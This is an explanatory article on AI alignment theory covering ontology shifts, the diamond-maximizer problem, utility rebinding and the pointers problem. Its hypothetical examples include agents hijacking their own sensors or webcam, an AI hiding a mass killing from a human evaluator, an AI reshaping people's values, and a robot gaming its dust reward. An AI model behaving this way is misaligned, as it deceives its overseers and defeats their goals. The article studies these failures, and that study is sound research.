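# Whether a system can optimize for goals stated outside its learned concepts

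## What does it mean for a goal to lie outside a system's concepts?

An AI system that learns from data develops its own set of concepts and distinctions for representing the world, called its *ontology*. A program trained to sort photographs of animals separates cats from dogs but ignores the make of the camera. A chess program represents pieces and squares but not the material of the board. Training also produces the system's skill at reaching goals, but it is not obvious that this skill extends beyond the system's concepts. A system may be very good at pursuing goals it can represent, yet unable to pursue one that depends on differences its concepts do not capture.

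Designers need to know whether a system can optimize for goals outside its concepts, because they want to give AI systems goals stated in human terms, and a system's concepts may not match human ones. If a system's concepts also limit the goals it can hold, then it is less plausible that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals depart from what its designers intended, could end up with any goal whatever, as people often worry.

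Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera and a neural network with two *learned features*, which are quantities the network computes from the camera image and uses in later computation. The features are each box's colour and position. The robot also has a *world model*, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. For example, it predicts that the red box will be further left if the arm pushes it left. During training, the robot received *reward*, a numerical score for its behaviour, such as one point for each box it put on the correct shelf. A *utility function* assigns a number to each state or history of the world, with higher numbers for preferred ones, and is the usual way to represent what a system pursues. A system's utility function need not match its reward. A robot that earned its points by filling shelves may come out of training pursuing full shelves,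 whether or not the boxes are on the correct ones.

Now the manager tells the robot to gather the heavy boxes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats an agent's goal as a utility function on the states in the agent's own ontology. By that definition, the robot can't have the goal "gather the heavy boxes", because the states in its ontology don't include weight. So it helps to define *goal* more broadly, as anything that ranks states of the world, and then ask which of those rankings a given system can represent.

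Real robots have the same problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries cups. A person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but closeness to the table is not among the preferences the robot can represent. A standard learning method treats the push as evidence about a preference the robot can represent, so the robot learns the wrong preference.

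### A test for whether a system can express a goal

Let φ be the function that takes each state of the world to what the system represents of it, and let R be a goal, which gives each state a number. The system can express R only if, for every pair of states s and s′,

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies R(s) = R(s′).

The goal R must assign the same number to any two states that the system does not distinguish. If this condition holds, some rule r computes R from the representation alone, so that R(s) = r(φ(s)). If it fails, no such rule exists, because r would have to return two different numbers for the same input. The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general version, in which any two states that φ merges must share some chosen property. Here that property is their value under R.

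The robot's goal lies outside its concepts. Let s be the warehouse with a red 40-kilogram box in the loading bay, and s′ the same warehouse with a red 2-kilogram box in the same spot. The boxes have the same colour and position, so φ(s) = φ(s′), but R(s) = 1 and R(s′) = 0.

Suppose the engineers train the robot on the goal anyway. In the dissertation's construction, a merged state gets a weighted average of the rewards of the states inside it. If 80% of the red boxes and 20% of the blue ones are heavy, a red box in the bay counts for 0.8 and a blue one for 0.2, so the best the robot can learn to do is fetch red boxes. This may work well for months, until a shipment of light red boxes arrives. A robot that fails the test can therefore still do its job, but any success it has depends on a correlation between color and weight that it cannot check.

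Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and made a version of this condition their first requirement, that a person's true objective must be realizable in the robot's representation. They cite a sweeping robot whose reward depends only on how much dust it collects. It earns the most reward by dumping dust on the floor and sweeping it up again, and nothing in its representation marks the dumping as bad. A robot that kept everything its sensors record could satisfy the requirement, but Bobu and colleagues point out that learning from such a representation takes a massive amount of varied data. A practical φ therefore discards some information, and some goals will depend on that information.

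A robot may still be unable to optimize for a goal that passes the test, because the rule r may be complicated and many robots can only use simple rules. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, follows common practice in writing reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = wᵀφ(s). If one feature is "red" and the other is "on the left", no weights give one point to red boxes on the left and blue boxes on the right and zero to the other boxes, even though the robot represents everything the goal mentions.

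The system's world model must also be able to predict whether the goal will be met. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) requires that a representation be sufficient to predict both expected reward and its own next state. The goal "Get every box to the end of the conveyor" concerns only position, so the robot can score the result accurately. But if heavy boxes slide off at the bend, the robot can't predict which ones will fall, because it doesn't represent weight.

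A system can have the concepts to express a goal and still miss it because it has the facts wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reconstructs a language model's internal map as the model navigates a grid, and checks its moves against both that map and the real grid. An agent that misses its target can still be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. For example, a robot that goes to the wrong bay for a red box may be able to express the goal but be wrong about where the box is.

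### Five kinds of goal

People describe several different situations as a goal "outside" a system's concepts, and only two of them actually fail the test.

The mildest case is a *new combination*. The manager asks for red boxes within two metres of the door. The robot has no single feature for that, but its features for colour and position fully determine which boxes qualify.

"Gather the heavy boxes" depends on a *merged distinction*, one that the robot does not draw but could learn to draw, for example because its arm motor uses more current under a heavier load. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives an everyday case. Someone walking to the park can treat all routes as the same, but if they also want coffee on the way, they need to distinguish the routes that pass the café from the others. The paper proposes that goals determine which distinctions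 an agent's description of the world contains, whereas the usual view is that an agent describes the world first and evaluates it afterwards. This is a theoretical framework supported by a review of existing findings, and nobody has shown that trained networks work this way in general. If they do, we should expect a system to have merged whatever distinctions its earlier task allowed it to ignore.

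Some learners can never learn the concepts a goal requires, because the goal lies outside every hypothesis they can form. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an agent called AIXI-atomic that has enormous computing power but can only consider universes made of indivisible classical atoms. Its goal is to make diamond, which it counts as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. In the real universe, where atoms have parts, no amount of evidence would lead it to the right physics. Its best explanation of what its camera shows would be a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds it the pictures.

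The difference between this case and a merged distinction lies in the learner, not the goal. If the robot's network were replaced with a fixed table that had columns for colour and position and no way to add another, "heavy" would be as unreachable for the robot as real carbon is for AIXI-atomic. Current robot learning is often closer to the table than one might think. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidate features.

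A robot can at least detect that its list of objectives is too short. In the 2020 work on the cup-carrying arm, Bobu and colleagues had the robot jointly estimate which objective the person has and a number β for how closely the person's pushes follow it. If β is low for every objective on the list, the list probably lacks the person's objective. They acknowledge that some objective on a long list can fit almost any single push fairly well, so the robot may need many pushes to detect the problem.

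Other goals *refer to nothing real*. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about human values, considers somebody who values the happiness of ghosts, and mentions perpetual motion machines as another concept that probably refers to nothing real. People can still want things that don't exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* observes, a person can search for a fountain of eternal youth but cannot stumble across one. Similarly, an agent's ontology may include a detailed concept of ghosts even though the world contains none. The formal test is useless for such goals, because if no possible state of the world contains a ghost, R gives every state the same number, and a constant passes for any φ.

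Finally, a goal can be well defined but *computationally hopeless*. As an exception to the idea that intelligence can serve any goal, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the goal of making the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random, and nobody knows a much better way to get a chosen output from SHA512 than trying inputs one by one. A similar goal in the warehouse would be to arrange the boxes so that the hash of the list of colours and positions begins with 100 zero bits. The robot represents everything on that list, so the goal passes the test, but finding an arrangement would take around 10³⁰ attempts, or some 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

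### Three meanings of "can optimize for"

Whether a system can optimize for a goal also depends on what help it gets. It might succeed as soon as somebody tells it the goal, after further learning has changed its features, or by trial and error against an outside score. For example, if the robot can see the reading from a scale under the loading bay, it can bring boxes in one at a time, keep those that raise the reading by a lot, and take the others back. It will collect heavy boxes without any concept of weight, but it will have to carry every box in the building because it cannot tell which ones are heavy while they are on the shelf.

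The answer changes from cell to cell:

| Kind of goal | At once, when told | After further learning | By trial and error against a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination (red boxes near the door) | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Merged distinction (heavy boxes) | Only by a stand-in such as colour | Yes, if some sensor picks up the difference | Yes, as long as the score is there |
| Outside every hypothesis (real diamond, for AIXI-atomic) | No | No, short of a redesign | Possibly |
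| Refers to nothing real (happy ghosts) | It can search but not succeed | It can only find out that there are none | There is nothing to score |
| Computationally hopeless (the hash) | No | No | No better than guessing |

AIXI-atomic has an absurd explanation of its camera, but it predicts the camera's pictures correctly. A similar agent could presumably predict a score just as well, and choose actions that raise it, while being wrong about what the score measures.

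### How a goal is written and what it refers to

An engineer could easily add the word "heavy" to the robot's list of goals, and the robot would then hold the goal in one sense. But if the word in practice makes the robot pursue red boxes, it is hard to say that the robot's internal goal is about weight.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics. The *syntax* of a goal is the form in which an agent represents it. The *semantics* is what that form refers to, which in their main example is a preference among policies (rules for choosing actions). A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Goals written differently can also recommend similar behaviour, as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" do, although Abel and Ho suggest that the second is easier to plan from.

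Under their distinction, a goal can also be inexpressible because of its form, rather than because the system lacks concepts about boxes. They restate a 2021 theorem about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. In any standard finite environment, there is at least one way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express.

A robot has to make two trips and can take the left or right aisle on each. Its manager doesn't mind which aisle it takes, as long as it takes the same one both times. The first trip earns a reward of x for left and x′ for right, and the second earns y for left and y′ for right. The acceptable totals are then x + y and x′ + y′, and the unacceptable ones are x + y′ and x′ + y. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones, and these rewards cannot express the manager's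 preference. If the robot's state records which aisle it used first, the reward for the second trip can depend on the first, so a richer ontology can make up for a limited goal language.

Researchers can now find a goal in its written form inside a working language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, prompts listing two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes. They found that the next task is encoded in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text. They could turn that output into a correct plain-English description of the task at least 90% of the time, three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began the relevant code. When they moved the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried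 out the same task in C++. The heads' output is therefore more abstract than the code the model writes.

The model keeps going back to the prompt for the goal and does not seem to hold it in memory while it works. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the prompt, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They argue that whether the model *has* a goal depends on whether a goal must be one state that lasts throughout the action or can be something the agent looks up when needed.

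For goals outside the model's concepts, the re-reading matters more than the label. A prompt can contain words for differences the model does not represent, and the attention heads can pass on only what the model makes of those words. The model could already carry out the tasks in these experiments, so it could always connect the written goal to what it referred to. A robot cannot do this if its list includes "heavy" but it has only colour and position to go by.

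## Can an agent be built to make diamonds if its picture of the world may change?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, posed the best-known test of whether a goal survives a change of concepts. The task, which nobody knows how to do, is to write a program that would make as much diamond as is physically possible when run on a computer of any size. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the goal exactly. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds (shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

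Diamond is simple, and unlimited computing power removes any difficulty in finding good plans, so neither planning nor the complexity often blamed for the difficulty of giving an AI human values can explain why this task is hard. A program that runs inside the world it acts on also faces problems such as keeping its goal when it rewrites itself, or realizing that an anvil dropped on its computer would end its plans. A simplified version of the task removes these problems by assuming that nothing can interfere with the computer and that there are no similar agents. Even then, the designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and they may not know how the agent's world model will represent it. Arbital calls this the *ontology identification problem*.

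### AIXI and the webcam

The natural starting point is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and reward. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight. AIXI drops the programs that predict wrongly and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but that no real computer can run AIXI. That limit doesn't matter for Yudkowsky's task, and a reduced version called AIXI-tl needs only finite computation because it considers only programs below a certain length and running time.

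AIXI pursues reward, so an engineer who wants diamonds has to replace the reward with a count of diamonds, but nothing in AIXI supplies that count. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and outputs predictions, such as the next bits from its webcam. The engineer knows what those bits mean, because they have to match the webcam's, but doesn't know how to interpret the program's internal workings. One program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in an unknown format. Another, in Arbital's example, might simulate a different universe, where an advanced civilization evolves and starts predicting the webcam. To get a count from that program, the engineer's formula would have to locate the civilization and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had estimated how much diamond there is in our universe.

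The engineer could reward pictures of diamonds instead, since a picture is a pattern of webcam bits. AIXI can express this goal perfectly, but it would then do something like build a machine that takes over the webcam and keeps showing it pictures of diamonds.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates Ring and Orseau's numerical argument that an agent may prefer to rewrite its own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets it do so. Suppose the box gives a reward of 1 per step, working without it gives 0.9 on average, and the agent thinks the box exists with probability P. The expected reward per step is at least P if the agent tries the box and at most 0.9P + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds about 0.91, and it can raise P by exploring.

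De Blanc points out that a goal about observations never needs translating, because the set of possible observations stays the same however much the agent's model of physics changes. He still finds such goals unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The same problem remains in more recent theory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, which roughly means one that puts little weight on differences in the distant future. But these functions still take the agent's history of actions and observations as their input, so a room full of diamonds and a flawless film of one get the same score if they leave the agent with the same history.

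### An agent that can imagine only atoms

A designer can make diamonds countable by fixing in advance how every hypothesis represents the world. AIXI-atomic, the agent from the previous section that considers only universes of indivisible classical atoms, works this way. Suppose its model represents each atom as a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A diamond atom is then a 6 followed by exactly four 6s, and a few lines of code can count them in any future the agent simulates. The agent weights the possible universes by how simple they are and how well they fit its observations, simulates each action in each universe, and picks the action with the highest expected number of diamond atoms. Arbital's description also assumes that the agent's computer has a specified location in every universe and that a fixed rule turns simulated light into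 webcam pictures.

In a universe made of classical atoms, this might well work. In ours, quantum experiments lead AIXI-atomic to conclude that a giant atomic computer is simulating quantum physics, and the code can then find tokens to count only in the universe around that computer. Under this theory, the carbon on the agent's workbench is data in the simulation. AIXI-atomic therefore chooses its actions for their effect on diamonds in an outside world that doesn't exist. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

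One can describe this as a mistake about physics. Arbital gives another description, that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of fundamental, indivisible carbon, and argues that the two are equivalent. To see why, write the expected utility of an action *a* as

EU(a) = P(atomic) × U(a, atomic) + P(quantum) × U(a, quantum).

Suppose that in an atomic world the action "press the carbon" makes 3 tonnes of diamond and "wait" makes 1. An agent that gives quantum worlds zero probability compares 3 with 1 and presses. A second agent is 99% sure the world is quantum, but its utility function returns 5 for every quantum outcome. It compares 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.98 with 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.96 and also presses. The constant adds the same amount to every action, and the small weight on atomic worlds narrows the gap without reversing it. The two agents will therefore make the same choice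 whatever the options are, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which one has the false belief and which one is indifferent between quantum outcomes.

Correcting the agent's beliefs is therefore not enough. If the engineers added quantum universes to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses but left the counting code unchanged, the code would find no type-6 tokens in those universes and return zero. The agent would then have the right physics but still direct its efforts at the unlikely case that the world is atomic.

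Programmers today could write tokens for protons and electrons instead. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Arbital advises looking for a design that doesn't depend on knowing the final physics, or at least clearly labeling the assumption that we know it.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

An *ontology shift* is a change in a system's concepts that leaves a goal stated in the old ones undefined or ambiguous. Restating the goal in the new concepts is called *utility rebinding*. Common sense seems to be enough to do this for carbon, since a sensible agent that learned some nuclear physics would take "carbon atom" to mean "nucleus with six protons". According to Arbital, no known formula would reliably give this result, but de Blanc worked out a method for very small models in 2011.

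His agent stands in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has utility 1 and the others 0. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells, but it has utilities for only four.

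De Blanc's solution is a map φ, this time from the new model to the old one. It assigns each new cell a probability distribution over the old cells, and the new cell's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He looks for a φ that lets each model approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new cell into the old model with φ, use the old model to predict what a step does, and translate the prediction back with a second map, φ⁻¹, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' sensor predictions should also agree.

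He measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)).

This is the average penalty for predicting with Q when the outcomes follow P. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows without limit as Q gives less and less probability to something that actually happens. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of what action x does in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of sensor readings. De Blanc looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

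Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹),

where each D is summed over the columns of the tables. His program started from random maps, adjusted them step by step to lower the total, and kept the best result of 10 runs.

In one term of the sum, an agent in the third of the five cells steps left, and the new model predicts with certainty that it will land in the second. De Blanc's best φ translates the third cell as the old second cell with probability 0.503 and the old third cell with probability 0.496. In the old model, a step left from these cells leads to the old first and second cells. Translated back, the prediction is about 0.51 for the first cell, 0.355 for the second and 0.13 for the third. The penalty depends on the probability given to the second cell, so it is ln(1/0.355), or about 1.04. A step right at the right end incurs no penalty, because both models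 predict that the agent stays put.

Multiplying an old goal's four utilities by φ gives its utilities in the new corridor:

| Old goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand in either middle cell | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc discusses only the right end, which carries over cleanly because the sensor identifies that cell in both models, leaving little doubt about what corresponds to what. "Anywhere between the ends" also carries over almost unchanged, for the same reason.

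The goal "Stand in the second cell" is harder to carry over to the new corridor. In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the third is two steps from the right end. An agent using de Blanc's map would go to the second cell, which is right if the programmer was counting from the left and wrong if the programmer wanted it two steps from the right-hand door. The four old utilities are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those utilities can determine which one the programmer meant.

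The map also creates preferences that nobody chose. The old goal did not specify a value for half-right cells, but the agent would choose a guaranteed place in the third cell over a gamble with a 40% chance of the second cell and a 60% chance of the left end, because 0.503 is more than 0.4.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and the computation is infeasible for large models. The corridor example is also a mild shift, because the new model is the old one with an extra cell. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems of varying difficulty, and that a large group of them involve changes of granularity. Going from atoms to quantum fields is presumably much harder than adding a cell,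 because the new model may contain nothing that behaves just like an atom.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Even a perfect map between models would leave some decisions open. An agent whose model includes only atoms treats all carbon as the same. When it learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than usual, which makes them heavier but doesn't change the bonds they form. The map would not determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

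The old goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, since the old model had no neutrons. The definition at the start of this section settles it with the words "any number of neutrons", but only somebody who already knew about neutrons could have written them. A method like de Blanc's would probably count carbon-14, because carbon-14 bonds as other carbon does and the method's map between models depends only on how things behave. A rule for matching predictions would then determine what is worth making.

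Whether the agent counts carbon-14 as carbon would also affect what it does. Nitrogen turns into carbon-14 when it absorbs neutrons, so an agent that counts carbon-14 could make diamond from the nitrogen in air, while an agent that doesn't would consider this a waste of nitrogen.

Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who grew up valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and planning, but not others, such as recursive language. They could know every fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal. Utility rebinding therefore involves a choice of values, and a designer who automates it makes that choice in advance for every borderline case, including ones the designer has never thought of. Arbital suggests that a formula might handle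 the part of the problem that would remain if carbon had only one isotope, and that the agent could flag the borderline cases and ask about them.

### Attaching the goal after the model is learned

Hibbard proposes letting the agent learn its model of the world first and connecting the goal to it afterwards. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model rather than what he sees, and his agent would likewise evaluate its model. It would spend a training period learning, choose the most probable model of its environment, and search that model for whatever fits a written specification, such as a particular person's health. It would then average the utility over all the hidden states that are possible under the model.

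Hibbard shows that such an agent can resist the delusion box. His toy world has three on/off variables. The agent sees only two, and it scores a point whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It can also overwrite its own sensor readings. Because one of the variables breaks its usual pattern 1% of the time, the agent has to keep watching the two visible ones to work out the third. Overwriting the readings would make its guesses worse, so it leaves the sensors alone. Hibbard notes that the incentive to leave them alone disappears if the world is fully predictable, since an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to look.

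This deals with the webcam problem, at least in the toy world, but it assumes an answer to the ontology shift, because Hibbard takes for granted an algorithm that matches specifications to structures in the model. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match, and that a match may change as the model does. For the diamond maximizer, the algorithm would have to match "a carbon atom with four carbon neighbours" to something in a model of quantum fields, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

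Matching would be easier if people could read the model. Arbital suggests restricting the hypotheses to a language that has legible categories but can still express an explanation for any computable stream of observations. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model that lists variables and how they influence one another from moment to moment. A goal could then refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", which makes no sense for a black-box program. Or the designers could write a search for things with the right structure (six of one part and six of another, bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron) and rerun it whenever the model changes. With luck, the best model would already have a category for diamond.

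The simplest network might simulate some other, illegible program. Searching for the cause of its diamond pictures could also mislead a very advanced agent. If the agent knew that a distant superintelligence could decide to run simulations of it, it might conclude that the most probable cause of those pictures is whatever the superintelligence chose.

Some researchers still hold versions of this hope. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), John Wentworth plans to search an AI's internal concepts for a good target to aim it at. This will be easier if different minds tend to form the same concepts. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposes taking a network that already has a concept of diamond and training it until it values diamonds, rather than relying on a formula.

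A practical agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. If its goal were defined at the chemical level, a revolution in nuclear physics might not affect the goal, as long as the agent knew how the levels fit together. But according to Arbital, nobody has worked out how to do probability with such multi-level models, even given unlimited computing power. Arbital suggests starting with two levels. It also says problems are likely well before the agent discovers any new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would already change the concepts its goal was written in.

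The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant. Its goal would then have to specify who the programmers are, and that specification can fail in the same way. If the agent defines a programmer as something made of carbon atoms, and its new picture of the world contains only quantum fields, it can't identify the programmers.

A reader's comment on Arbital's article objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. The reader argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to work out what a programmer is under the new physics, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust on their own. The reader agrees that getting agents to care about things in the real world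 is a problem, but finds the diamond example a strange way to describe it. The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic as a picture of any system that people would really build. It is weaker against the carbon-14 case, because an agent could learn everything about the isotope and still not know whether to want it.

### Goals defined by experiments or by computations

One can also try to state a goal in terms that every model shares, so that it doesn't need to be translated between models. Vanessa Kosoy does this in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). The agent never sees its reward, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by running some experiment, possibly one that takes many resources. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity doesn't see the life they save but could go and check. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and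 colleagues, 2024) also drops the usual assumption that an agent can always observe its reward.

Kosoy first shows that an agent can't learn to optimize some hidden rewards. If two states look the same under every possible experiment but have different rewards, the agent can never learn which action leads to the better one. She therefore assigns rewards to states defined by what the agent would observe after each course of action it might take, rather than to the labels in a model. Under this definition, two states that no experiment can tell apart are the same state. She requires the reward to be continuous and *affine*, which means that the reward of a 50:50 mixture of two states is the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

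One of her examples, similar to the warehouse robot in the previous section, is a robot that has to sort balls by weight. Each ball is solid gold or solid silver. The robot can see which metal a ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier, though it can find out by testing a ball. The test result defines "heavy", so the goal stays the same even if the robot later adopts a completely different theory of metals.

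This avoids de Blanc's problem but has drawbacks. Someone has to define "diamond" as an experiment, and Kosoy leaves open how to extend a reward beyond the one ontology in which its author can state it. She suggests choosing the simplest extension, but that might well treat carbon-14 differently from how the reward's author would want. The webcam problem also returns in an extreme form. Because a state is defined only by what the agent would observe, a fake that passes every test the agent could ever run counts as diamond. Kosoy also notes a difficulty with goals about the world after the agent is destroyed. If the agent observes nothing after that point, all such futures are the same state and get the same reward. A diamond maximizer that had used up all the other carbon could not distinguish a future in which its own hardware became diamond from one in which it became ash.

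In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead define goals over which computations the universe runs. They apply this to diamonds by choosing a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear meaning and stating the goal in terms of the histories that theory allows. A history counts as real if the universe, whatever it is ultimately made of, runs the computation that simulates it. The goal therefore applies under all of the agent's hypotheses, even those with very different physics. Asked how this solves ontology identification, Kosoy answered that the theory takes computations to be the correct ontology and translates other ontologies into it.

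The person writing the goal still has to choose the theory of physics. Kosoy and Appel point out that one could define diamond by its visible and chemical properties or by its molecular structure, that these definitions may pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others, and that no choice is the right one. They also don't know what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.

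Their original version also had an awkward requirement that running more computations can never make things worse. This made the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a new definition, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the requirement. All agents of this kind have goals over the same set of things, so it is at least clear what it means for two of them to want the same outcome. According to Ogren, the biggest remaining gap is a theory of learning, since nobody has yet proved that such an agent could learn to do well.

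That is progress on how to state the goal, but the program Yudkowsky asked for still doesn't exist. An ontology shift doesn't impair an agent's ability to plan. AIXI-atomic predicts its webcam input as accurately after the quantum experiments as before them, and it searches just as thoroughly for the best action. The corridor agent can still walk to any cell. But both agents lose the connection between the goal and what their designers had in mind. Because their predictions stay accurate and their plans stay coherent, neither agent gets any sign that something has gone wrong.

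## Can a system serve goals written in someone else's concepts?

While the diamond maximizer has to translate its own goal each time its picture of the world changes, an AI that works for people has to translate what they want from their concepts into the ones it plans with. John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. In *The Pointers Problem*, he analyzes it for an idealized person who has a causal model of the world, updates it correctly on evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real people fall short of this ideal, which presumably makes the problem worse.

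Most things this person cares about are *latent variables*, which people infer but never observe directly. For example, this person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches their eyes. Let X be what the person observes, Z the latent variables in their model, and u(Z) their utility. Because they can't observe Z, they choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[u(Z) | X, a].

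The person still wants u(Z) itself to be high, rather than their estimate of it. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, and a convincing forged letter would not give them what they want, even if they never learned the truth. The person also values the happiness of people they have never thought about, so u depends on variables their brain never computes. But Z is defined only inside the person's model, so, like the happiness of ghosts, it may correspond to nothing in the world or in the AI's model.

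If a helpful AI plans with the person's model, its predictions are as poor as theirs, but its own, better model may lack the variables that u takes as inputs. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to Z, and what "correspond" means. He expects some human concepts to have counterparts. For example, an alien could notice the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree provides information about others.

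### Asking people to rank worlds or actions

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In Wentworth's example, some of the worlds contain a mass killing in a country that gets little news coverage. Suppose the person assigns such a killing a utility of −100 and believes that 1% of peaceful-looking worlds contain one. The AI could stop the killing, which requires a visible tax that the person assigns a utility of −5, or it could keep reporters out of the country.

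| The AI's plan | What the pictures show | The person's estimate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Mass graves on the news | −100 | −100 |
| Stop the killing | Peace and a new tax | −6 | −5 |
| Keep reporters out | Peace | −1 | −100 |

An AI that maximizes the person's ranking will keep the reporters out. More pictures would help only if they happened to show the graves, and the AI has not yet learned that graves matter. Wentworth also points out that the last column assumes the pointers problem is solved. The person's estimate can be wrong about the killing only if "killing" in their model refers to something in the world.

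The person could skip the pictures and rank the AI's possible actions instead. This would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power, but a real person can't foresee most of the effects of a complicated action, and will get some of the others wrong. The action may also have no place in their model. If an AI asked a medieval farmer to rank "change a gene in the wheat so that it resists rust", the farmer's model would have no variable for the gene, and so no probability of a good harvest given that action. The AI could restate the action as "make wheat that doesn't sicken", but the farmer would then be ranking the AI's summary, and would miss whatever it left out.

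Watching what people do, instead of asking them, doesn't reveal how they would value errors in their estimates of Z, because their choices depend on those estimates. It also doesn't reveal how much they value the happiness of people they can't affect.

### Several problems under one name

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separates difficulties that people tend to treat as one. They all matter because a measure that tracks a goal well usually stops tracking it once somebody optimizes hard for the measure (Goodhart's law).

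People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI to optimize their verdicts, so somebody has to define what a person would judge with more time, knowledge and help. Designers also can't write out human values in full, so they need a short description that picks those values out and lets the AI learn the rest. Stuart Armstrong showed that behaviour fits too many combinations of values and irrationality for an AI to infer the values from it alone, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix this. For example, a person who competently pursues a utility function u makes the same choices as one who pursues −u and gets every decision backwards. An AI that is still unsure what people value may also have an incentive to change their values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

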